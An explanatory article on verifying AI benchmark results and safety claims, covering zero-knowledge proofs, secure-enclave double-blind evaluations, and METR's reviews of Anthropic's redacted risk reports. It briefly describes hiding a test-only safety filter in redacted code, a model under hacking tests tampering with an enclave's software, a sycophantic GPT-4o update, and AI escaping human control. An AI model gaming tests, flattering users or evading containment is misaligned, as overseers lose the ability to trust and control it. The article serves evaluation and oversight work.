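The largest model in a published proof system is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the system, FlashProve, which hides the model's weights. Anthropic wants providers to be able to commit to a model and prove that it produced each response, and suggests that such proofs could also help verify agreements to slow AI development. According to Solberg's comparison, FlashProve processes about 111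 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 processor when it works on 24 sequences at once, and a proof is about 19 megabytes.

At that speed, a sequence of 1,024 tokens takes nine seconds on average, or about $7.50 per million tokens at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. By default, each proof checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the sequence. That would be enough for 500 multiple-choice questions of that length, and the proofs would take 77 minutes. For longer replies, an optional setting checks every token, but it applies a looser rule than requiring each one to be the most likely. FlashProve also doesn't check random word choice or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

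Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the same calculation in Solberg's own serving software. Proving every reply at these rates would be far too expensive for a service with millions of users, but a benchmark has a fixed number of questions, and $32 is small compared with what experts charge to write them.

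### What makes the proofs expensive

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and this is surprisingly cheap to check. Suppose someone claims that A · B = C, where

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The verifier picks a random vector, such as v = (1, 2), and compares A · (B · v) with C · v. B · v is (17, 23), and multiplying that by A gives (63, 143), which matches C · v. If the 50 in C had been a 51, the second entry of C · v would have been 145, and the check would have failed. For matrices with n rows and columns, the check takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. If the entries of v are drawn at random from a large range, the check almost never misses an error. Modern provers use related methods on hidden matrices.

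The steps that need table lookups take the longest to prove. The slowest is usually softmax, which a language model uses to set how much each earlier token affects the current one. With 512 tokens and 32 attention heads, a single layer has 8.4 million attention scores. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which measured four models with between one and two billion parameters, found that softmax took 56 to 64 percent of the proving time. The matrix products for the model's main layers took only four to six seconds.

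The grid grows with the square of the text's length, so long answers require much more computation. For 16,384 tokens, Solberg's prover must commit to about 600 billion intermediate values and perform 700 billion lookups, and attention makes up about half of the work. For short texts, most of the work doesn't depend on length. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time for two versions of GPT-2 by only 1.8.

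Linking the proof to the committed weights can also take a lot of computation. The obvious way is to recompute the commitment inside the circuit, which means processing every weight. Lycklama and colleagues found that, for some models, such checks took more than 90 percent of the proving time. For VGG, an image-recognition network, their method cut the overhead of these checks from 11.5 times to 1.1 times.

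### Proving only a sample of the answers

A developer can avoid most of this computation by proving that the model produced only some of its answers, provided the developer can't choose which ones. It would first commit to all 500 answers and prove that 410 of them match the reference answers. This proof takes little computation because it doesn't involve running the model. A randomness beacon would then select 50 answers, and the developer would prove that the committed model produced each of them.

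The formula from NoCherry gives the chance of catching a developer that made up some of its answers:

| Made-up answers out of 500 | Inflation of the score | Chance that a sample of 50 includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 point | 41% |
| 25 | 5 points | 93% |
| 50 | 10 points | 99.6% |

This reduces the number of proofs by 90 percent and still makes large exaggerations very risky. The selected questions can stay hidden from the public because the proofs don't reveal them, whereas NoCherry opens items for inspection. As with NoCherry, the developer must be allowed only one draw of questions.

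### Commit first, then see the questions

Even a proof of every answer can mislead if the developer knew the questions when choosing the model's weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) tests this weakness in systems that certify accuracy, fairness or privacy. In one experiment, a model scored over 99 percent on the audit data and under 30 percent on new data from the same source.

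The proofs in such a case are valid and the certified model is the one in use, but its audit score doesn't reliably predict how it will do on new questions. Assuming that it does is reasonable only if the model was independent of the audit questions, and a provider that sees those questions before committing to a model can shape the model around them. Requiring proof that the provider followed the agreed training method doesn't help, because the provider also controls the training data.

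Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Some of the six don't specify when the provider sees the data, but their designers suggest using public datasets, which the provider can study in advance.

The repair is to fix the order of events. The provider commits to its model, and only then does the auditor supply test data that is independent of the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues proved that, under their version of this procedure, a model that passes really has the certified property on the whole source of questions, up to a small error. A standard bound shows why fresh questions work. If the auditor draws n questions independently, the probability that chance raises the score by at least ε above the model's true accuracy is no more than

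exp(−2nε²)

For 500 questions and an excess of 10 percentage points, the bound is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. For an excess of 5 points, the bound is 8 percent, so an excess that small could still be luck.

Fresh questions are expensive for an expert benchmark. The provider sees the questions when it produces its proofs, so the auditor can't safely reuse them for that provider's next model. Luck and colleagues think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it relies on a public test set or reuses one that the provider has largely seen. SWE-bench Verified is public, and a benchmark like FrontierMath, with a few hundred problems, would soon run out of unseen ones.

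Some claims don't depend on a sample of questions in this way. Zhong and colleagues prove that a model gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of a chosen one, so that a small change, such as a typing error in a patient's symptoms, can't alter the predicted risk. The proof doesn't show whether the answer is correct. Their system took five minutes to handle a network with 2.9 million parameters, which is thousands of times smaller than a modern language model.

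### Wrong reference answers and human graders

The circuit compares the model's answers with the reference answers, even if the reference answers are wrong. A developer could therefore have produced a valid proof of its FrontierMath score while many of the problems were still faulty.

Many benchmarks have no reference answer that a program can compare with a model's output. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies checks that rely on an outside source, such as a physician's judgement or a laboratory test, and proves that some of them can't be zero-knowledge, however much time the verifier has. For example, to confirm a laboratory test result for a secret drug molecule, the verifier has to send the molecule to the laboratory, and so has to know what it is.

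The proof becomes possible if the outside source signs its answers. For a test like First Proof, each referee could sign a verdict together with the solution it refers to. The developer could then prove that at least six of its ten committed solutions have a validly signed verdict of "correct", without publishing the solutions. The referees would still read the solutions, and the public would have to trust the referees to judge them correctly and keep the signing keys secure.

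### ZkAudit and the training data

A proof of a score doesn't show whether the model was trained on the test data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its training data and final weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then choose a function of the data and weights, and the developer proves that function's output without revealing either.

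For a benchmark, F could count how many test questions appear in the training data. A proven count of zero would be much stronger evidence than OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on FrontierMath. The developer couldn't leave the leaked questions out of the committed data, because training on the remaining data would give different weights. But a simple count would miss paraphrases and translations, so the auditor would have to design F to look for them. ZkAudit also reveals the architecture and doesn't protect against someone who manipulates the training data.

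The main obstacle is cost. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes training as far harder to prove than a model's answers because it is long, often random and much more complex. As a rough estimate, proving training on 10 trillion tokens would cost about $160 million for a 32-billion-parameter model if each token cost as little to prove as it does with Sable. The real cost would be higher because training also involves calculating how to adjust every weight.

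### The committed model and the one customers use

A benchmark proof applies to the deployed model only if the provider also proves its replies to customers, or at least accepts challenges to them. Even an honest provider may fail those challenges, because Sable and FlashProve prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while companies normally serve one that calculates with fractions. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the model in the proof is therefore a stand-in for the one customers use.

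The whole-number and original versions of a model usually score about the same. On two newer Qwen models, Solberg's whole-number versions came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick picked a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. If these differences occurred independently at the lower rate, only about one in 1,100 replies of 100 tokens would match the 16-bit model's reply exactly. Either the provider would have to serve the whole-number version to everyone, as Solberg recommends, or the verifier would have to tolerate differences.

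Song's system takes the second approach. It records the model's ordinary calculation while serving a customer, then proves that a random sample of the steps is correct within the expected rounding error. If half of the work is wrong, the chance that 105 samples all miss the errors is 2^−105, so even a provider that can retry 2^64 times has almost no chance of passing. Song has so far tested complete proofs mainly on small models. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

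The default setting accepts a reply even if just under half of the calculation or just under half of the tokens are wrong. Song chose this setting to detect providers that secretly switch to a cheaper model, a switch that usually affects the whole reply. Lowering the limit to 10 percent makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. That limit is still too loose for a benchmark, where changing one digit can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

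## Testing a Gemini model inside a secure enclave

A developer that proves its benchmark score in zero knowledge still has to see the test questions. A secure enclave lets the developer's model answer the questions without the developer reading them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partner organisations reported what they believe is the first such test of a company's secret model on another organisation's secret questions. Over the previous two years, researchers had tried the method on public models and data.

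### TRUCE's five arrangements

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, describe a platform from Microsoft Research India on which a model owner and a test owner can choose among five ways to run a private test:

| Arrangement | Whom or what the two sides must trust |
|---|---|
| The test owner sends questions to the model's API | The model owner, not to train on the questions |
| The test owner runs an open model | The test owner, to report the true score |
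| A third party receives the model and the questions | The third party, to protect both and report the true score |
| An enclave receives the model and the questions | The chip's maker and the agreed program |
| The two owners compute the score jointly | The cryptography and, in the fastest versions, each other |

Epoch AI uses the first arrangement when it tests OpenAI's models on FrontierMath. NIST offers the third arrangement, through a programme that tests volunteered models on unseen data in a closed environment.

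The fifth arrangement is multi-party computation, in which two sides calculate with numbers that stay split between them. Suppose a company has the secret weight 7, an institute has the secret input 4, and they need the product modulo 23. All other arithmetic is also modulo 23. In a preparatory step, the company receives the random number 5 and the institute receives 9. The product of these two numbers is 45 mod 23 = 22, and each side also receives a random part of it, 10 for the company and 12 for the institute.

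1. The company sends 7 − 5 = 2, and the institute sends 4 − 9, which is 18 modulo 23.
2. The company calculates 2 × 18 + 18 × 5 + 10, which leaves 21.
3. The institute calculates 2 × 9 + 12, which leaves 7.

The two parts together make 28, the product of 7 and 4. Neither side has learned the other's number, because each subtracted a random number from its own before sending it. The two sides keep their parts separate until they combine them for the final score.

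A language model needs billions of multiplications, so the two sides exchange enormous amounts of data. Rajore and colleagues measured the time per test item on Nvidia H100 processors:

| Model | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Joint computation | Data exchanged in joint computation, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (text) | 1.37 ms | 1.61 ms | 1.3 s | 1.4 TB |
| Airavata (Hindi text) | 8.32 ms | 8.45 ms | 12.2 s | 76 TB |
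| Llama 2 7B (text) | 52.98 ms | 53.54 ms | 12.3 s | 199 TB |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.55 ms | 0.58 ms | 0.3 s | 3.2 TB |

For Llama 2, the enclave added about 1 percent to the running time, while joint computation took 232 times as long. At these speeds, the full test of 5,153 items would take under five minutes in the enclave and 17.6 hours by joint computation. The enclave's overhead was highest for BERT, at 17.5 percent, but each item took less than two milliseconds. These times are averages over only ten samples, so the small differences are uncertain.

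Joint computation also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, and the fastest systems rely on everyone following the protocol. An enclave can hide the architecture as well as the weights.

### Checking the quality of hidden questions

TRUCE also includes an audit of the test set. As in NoCherry, the owner commits to every item and opens a random sample, but an auditor picks the sample rather than a public randomness beacon. If more than 5 percent of the items are bad, the chance that 100 random items all pass is below 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent.

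The audit alone can't show that the owner tests models on the committed items, but Rajore and colleagues point out that an enclave can easily check this. The owner sends the items and salts to the enclave, where the program recomputes the commitments and compares them with the published ones before running the test. Without an enclave, the owner would need a zero-knowledge proof that it had used the committed items.

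The enclave could also run the audit and release only "pass" or "fail". This would work for faults that a program can detect, such as duplicate questions, but finding an error in a research-level mathematics problem may still require an expert to read it.

### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave test with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used GPT-2, an old open model from OpenAI, in place of a secret Anthropic model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret questions.

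The trial ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The researcher wrote the test program using mock versions of the model and data in the same format as the real ones. Staff from both sides then reviewed the program and approved it through PySyft, OpenMined's software for working with data that belongs to someone else.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The researcher could see the model's full architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not achieve the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

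### Attestable Audits

A test in an enclave can also give customers evidence about the model they are using. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for this at the University of Cambridge. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. It then publishes the statement in a public log.

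A customer later sends a prompt to another enclave, which loads a model only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. The reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. So a company can't pass the audit with one model and secretly answer these prompts with another. Unlike the challenges that South and colleagues proposed, this check covers every reply.

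Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B. The enclaves had no graphics processor and little memory, so the team compressed each of the model's weights to four bits.

| | Enclave, 4-bit | Ordinary processor, 4-bit | Graphics processor, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
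| Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 48 times as much per token as the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the ordinary processor with the graphics processor, so it leaves out the cost of the enclave. Most of the difference arises because the enclave lacked a graphics processor, and the team expected an overhead as low as fivefold on enclaves that include one.

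The enclave did not noticeably change the accuracy of the compressed model. The two 4-bit runs differed by 1.2 points, less than the standard error of about 2.2 points for a score on 500 questions. The full-precision model scored 7.5 points higher than the enclave version, partly because it also had room for longer texts. The system lets an enclave compress a model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. This shows that the compressed model came from the original, but not that its score is a good estimate of the original's.

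Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader can rely on the one they trust. But each enclave holds the secrets, so breaking any one of them is enough to leak them.

### A Gemini model and unused prompts

The 2026 pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a secret model supplied by Google DeepMind, on prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The AILuminate family contains 59,624 test prompts in all, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

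The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the test. AVERI is a non-profit that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test, using its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

Trask and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals*, the pilot's technical report, that they knew of no company that had given an outside evaluator a readable copy of a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

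### How the hardware hides data and identifies software

The pilot ran on one rented Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. The processor encrypts everything the enclave keeps in main memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The key stays in hardware that no software can read, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave separately encrypts anything it writes to disk.

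Encryption doesn't help if the program inside the enclave sends the data to somebody else. The users therefore need to know which software is running, from the firmware and operating system to the test program. Each layer hashes the next one before starting it. In simplified form:

- m₁ = H(firmware)
- m₂ = H(m₁, operating system)
- m₃ = H(m₂, container software)
- m₄ = H(m₃, test application)

where H is the hash function. Changing one line of the operating system changes m₂, and therefore m₃ and m₄ as well. The enclave puts these measurements in an attestation report, which it signs with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips, so a user can check that the signature came from a genuine one.

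A user must also check that the report is new and comes from the machine that will receive the data. The user sends a random number that the report has to include, so nobody can reuse an old report. The enclave creates a key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the report. The user's encrypted connection depends on that key, so a cloud company can't show the user a report from a genuine enclave while diverting the data to an ordinary server.

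Bicakci (2026) explains in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that attestation can show that an approved system processed the unaltered input, but not that the system made a good decision. An enclave will run a benchmark as written even if many of its reference answers are wrong.

### What reproducible builds add

A measurement such as m₂ is a long number that shows the software hasn't changed, but not what the software does. To learn that, users need to connect the number to source code that they or someone they trust can read.

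A reproducible build connects the published source code to the measurement in the attestation report. The developers publish the code and the exact instructions for turning it into a program, and anyone who follows the instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. A user can then hash the file and compare the result with the measurement. Ordinary builds often produce files that differ because they include details such as the time of the build.

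Not every user has to rebuild the software, because one person who rebuilds it and gets a different hash can expose a substitution by publishing the mismatch. Users can't check the lowest layer of the processor's own software this way, because Intel keeps it secret. Trask and colleagues argue that relying on this layer adds little to the trust users already place in Intel, whose key signs the report. Every user of the hardware also gets the same code, so a cloud company can't change it to target one customer.

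### Approving code that neither side can fully read

These tools were designed to protect one customer from a cloud company. In a benchmark test, two customers share the machine and also want protection from each other. If both can read all the code, the solution is simple. For example, two millionaires who want to know which is richer can agree on a short program that receives both bank balances, outputs the richer person's name and deletes everything. Each checks that the enclave is running this program before sending their balance.

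Google and an evaluator can't easily do the same, because Google's code for running the model contains trade secrets. The evaluator may also want to hide its grading method. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the method could build a model that merely does well on that measure.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side redact parts of its code if the redacted parts use only functions from an agreed list. A complex model consists of elementary operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, which are the same in every public machine-learning library. A redacted program might look like this:

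```
def reply(prompt):
    x = to_numbers(prompt)
    x = [redacted: calls only multiply, add, softmax]
    return to_text(x)
```

The evaluator doesn't learn how Google arranges the operations, but knows that none of them can open a network connection. OpenMined's program syft-restrict checks the redacted code against the list. The evaluator's hidden code needs a further restriction because the evaluator receives the output. A function that copied the model's weights into a results file would reveal the weights without using the network.

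The list controls where data can go, but not what the hidden code is for. Multiplication and addition are enough to build a second model or a safety filter that customers never get. A developer that wanted to cheat as Volkswagen did on emissions tests could hide such a filter in the redacted code and switch it on for the test.

### One prompt and one weight file

Suppose AVERI has a reserve prompt that asks for help with a cyberattack, and Google has the file with the model's weights. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the test would go as follows:

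1. One side starts and pays for the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no special access to the data.
2. AVERI and Google each request an attestation report and check it.
3. Google sends the weight file and its code over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. AVERI sends the prompt and its code in the same way.
4. Each side receives the other's code, with any redactions, and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have done so.
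5. Google's software loads the weights. The prompt reaches it through a local channel between programs on the same machine.
6. The model calculates a reply. The enclave sends the encrypted reply to AVERI.
7. AVERI decrypts and grades the reply. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key, which makes anything left in its memory unreadable.

The two sides decide in advance who receives the output. This choice protects the prompts as well as the replies, because a reply often repeats much of the prompt. If Google had received the replies, it could have worked out what AVERI had asked.

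The general design has the enclave calculate the scores and release only totals. In the pilot, AVERI's staff graded the replies themselves, so the attestation doesn't cover the grading. Access in AVERI's test was as follows:

| | Google | AVERI | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | No |
| Google's code | Yes | In part | Open-source parts only |
| Prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Replies | No | Yes | No |
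| Result | Confidential report | Yes | No score |

AVERI's report to Google contained comments and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### How much the pilot proved

Google said in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that it "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Google probably did not see the prompts in this pilot, but the technical report discloses three weaknesses in the evidence that it could not have seen them.

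Some of Google's code was not inspected. To use the list of approved functions, Google would have had to rewrite the model's software using only public components, which was too much work for the project. AVERI knowingly accepted the gap in inspection and had to trust that the uninspected code did not pass prompts to Google.

The operating system was also not fully reproducible. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can produce an identical file.

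The most serious weakness is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Enclaves protect a customer as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. In this test, the cloud company also owned the model, so AVERI relied partly on Google to confirm that Google couldn't read the prompts. Checking Intel's signature directly, or using another company's cloud, would have reduced this dependence. The 2024 trial avoided the problem because Microsoft, whose cloud it used, owned neither the model nor the data.

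Researchers published physical attacks on enclaves in 2025, such as BadRAM, which Schnabl and colleagues cite. These attacks imply that users must trust whoever has physical access to the machine as well as the chip.

The pilot still offered much better protection than an API. Accidental leaks were much less likely, and Google would probably have had to tamper with the system deliberately to read the prompts. That is a large improvement for a benchmark owner mainly worried about carelessness, but less reassuring for a government agency with secret questions about cyberattacks, one of the uses Isaac and colleagues have in mind.

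AVERI also had to trust Google about which model it was testing. Trask and colleagues don't describe a step that compares the weights in the enclave with those that Google uses for its customers. Schnabl and colleagues' public log would allow this comparison if Google also served its customers from enclaves. A simpler but weaker check would be to send some harmless prompts to both versions and compare the replies.

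Outsiders can check very little of this, because the report contains no score, running time or number of prompts. It gives the enclave's overhead as less than 5 percent, but that figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the processor, not from the Gemini test. Nobody has published a measurement for Gemini, though the figure is plausible, since Rajore and colleagues independently measured about 1 percent for Llama 2. Even 5 percent would be tiny compared with the 41- to 95-fold overhead of recent zero-knowledge systems.

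The report has 30 authors, all from organisations that took part, and half the authors list Google as an affiliation. MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the test and refuses cash from leading AI companies, but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

### Models that need many machines

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a modest choice, described by Google in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family. It fitted on one H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, that memory holds at most 40 billion weights, with no room left for the calculation. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 H100s just to store them.

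Every machine in such a group would need its own attestation, and the machines would have to encrypt the data they exchange. Encryption doesn't hide when messages are sent, and Trask and colleagues warned after the 2024 trial that the timing of messages between processors could reveal secrets about the model. The 2026 team plans to extend the method next to groups of H100 and newer B200 processors.

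Testing AI agents is also difficult because some tests, such as BrowseComp, require web searches that would reveal to outsiders what the questions are about. A sealed enclave suits tests that need no outside connection, or those that can run in a complete practice environment the evaluator puts inside.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain a model during tests of its hacking skills. If the model altered its weights or the surrounding software, the measurements would no longer match and the enclave would stop. The procedure in their report would not be enough for this, because it measures each layer only as it loads. They warn that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash. A model that gained similar access might do the same.

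Enclaves could also give evaluators deeper access than an API does. Evaluators normally need a model's weights to run safety tests that examine its internal calculations. An evaluator's program could run these tests inside the enclave and release only the agreed findings. The pilot did not try this. Each program would need its own review, because internal values can reveal how a model works.

### Legal agreements and code review

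Trask and colleagues conclude that the main delay now comes from negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, not from computing. The 2024 trial partly supports this, since nearly 27 of its 28 minutes went on steps other than transferring files and running the test. But the trial used five rows of data and no real secrets, and the 2026 report doesn't say how long the lawyers and reviewers took.

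Their conclusion is convincing for a small model on one processor, but the engineering for larger models is unfinished. Even in the pilot, replacing Google's private code was too much work. Replacing it would have made the review easier, because AVERI could have checked the redacted code against a list instead of accepting it on trust.

Repeated tests should need less negotiation, because two organisations could reuse a contract and an approved program and review only the changes. Participants in both trials wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. People would first have to agree on what the icon certifies. NIST is working with OpenMined on AI evaluations that use PySyft and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

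## Redacted safety reports and private comparisons between labs

An enclave can run an agreed test on a secret model, but AI developers also have secrets that no benchmark covers, such as how they trained a model, what it did in internal tests and how good their unreleased models are. Anthropic has let an outside organisation read its confidential safety reports and comment on them publicly. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has proposed a way to check later which model a developer tested. Bricman, who designed Hashmarks, has proposed a way for labs to find out whether a rival is far ahead without disclosing their scores.

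### What METR could read and publish

Anthropic's risk reports assess whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models, published five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

Anthropic gave METR its report with and without redactions and asked METR to judge the redactions publicly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers what Anthropic removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions fairly small and reasonable, covering details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers knew the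 rest of the text was complete.

METR also checked some of what Anthropic told it. It sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. It managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. When METR asked for details about one answer, Anthropic investigated, found evidence against that answer and revised the report. METR could not publish the answers or directly verify some of the figures Anthropic gave it.

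METR read all five redacted passages in the next report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concludes that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. However, METR thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. METR also corrected the labels on two redactions. One passage that Anthropic had withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and another concerned operational security as well as public safety.

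A review of redactions is limited to what a company wrote down and then removed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers a report that had no specific redactions for METR to judge but relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had never included. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the public report.

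The terms changed from one review to the next:

| Published | What METR read | Anthropic's control over METR's text | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, internal documents, private answers | Review before publication | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Full report, private answers | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026 | Confidential supplement, private answers | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
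| October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Redaction | Removed most of the key evidence from METR's main assessment |

Anthropic never used its veto, even in May, when METR wrote that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. In March and May, METR could also tell the public that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR still wanted Anthropic to control only redactions. In a joint exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI allowed METR more editorial independence and more direct access to confidential information than in earlier outside evaluations, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

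The October review still used the old terms, which METR had agreed to before Anthropic announced deeper access for evaluators (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

### More access, more redactions

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators would read this material and publish their conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.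 METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR was able to publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The report discloses the removals and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing the removed information.

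METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, drew on the private version of Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, a correction it could make only because it had read the private version.

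Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, and this matters more when the evidence is ambiguous. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Cotra also doubts that "auditing" is the right word yet, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify.

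Anthropic could make its redactions easier to check later by publishing a salted hash of each removed passage. If Anthropic released a passage after a few years, METR could confirm that it was the text METR had read, and anyone else could confirm that it had not changed since Anthropic published the hash.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Besides METR, Anthropic named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators in October. It was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

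A pledge to work with auditors leaves open what they may read or publish. METR's terms with Anthropic varied widely on both points within thirteen months. Under Anthropic's policy, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. An auditor that gets most of its income from one company could also find it hard to criticise that company.

### One model name, many systems

An auditor's findings apply to the system the auditor examined, and customers may be using a different one under the same name. A hosted model's replies depend on its weights, hidden instructions, safety filters, search tools, settings and the software that runs it. The provider can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New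 Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to replies, which is meant to show when the underlying configuration has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprint observations for six model names over two months. They concluded that none of the names referred to a configuration stable enough for later readers to know what an evaluation had covered, even when the name included a date and was supposed to refer to a fixed version. A new fingerprint doesn't prove that the model behaves differently, but it leaves the reader unsure whether it does.

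### Tang's hashes and escrow

Tang met a similar problem when SpaceXAI asked for help in publishing the recommendation engine behind its "For You" feed. Releasing the weights could help fraudsters, and it still wouldn't show which system had been running. In August 2026, Tang proposed three steps for AI models:

1. The developer includes a hash of each deployed version in the model's name.
2. An enclave runs the safety tests and permanently records the full transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
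3. The developer places the model in escrow, meaning that a third party stores it, and agrees in advance when the third party will release it.

In Tang's example, the stored model is released once public models have overtaken it on every risk that people track. Anyone could then hash it, compare the result with the old name and rerun the tests. Before the release, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the model with that hash had produced particular replies.

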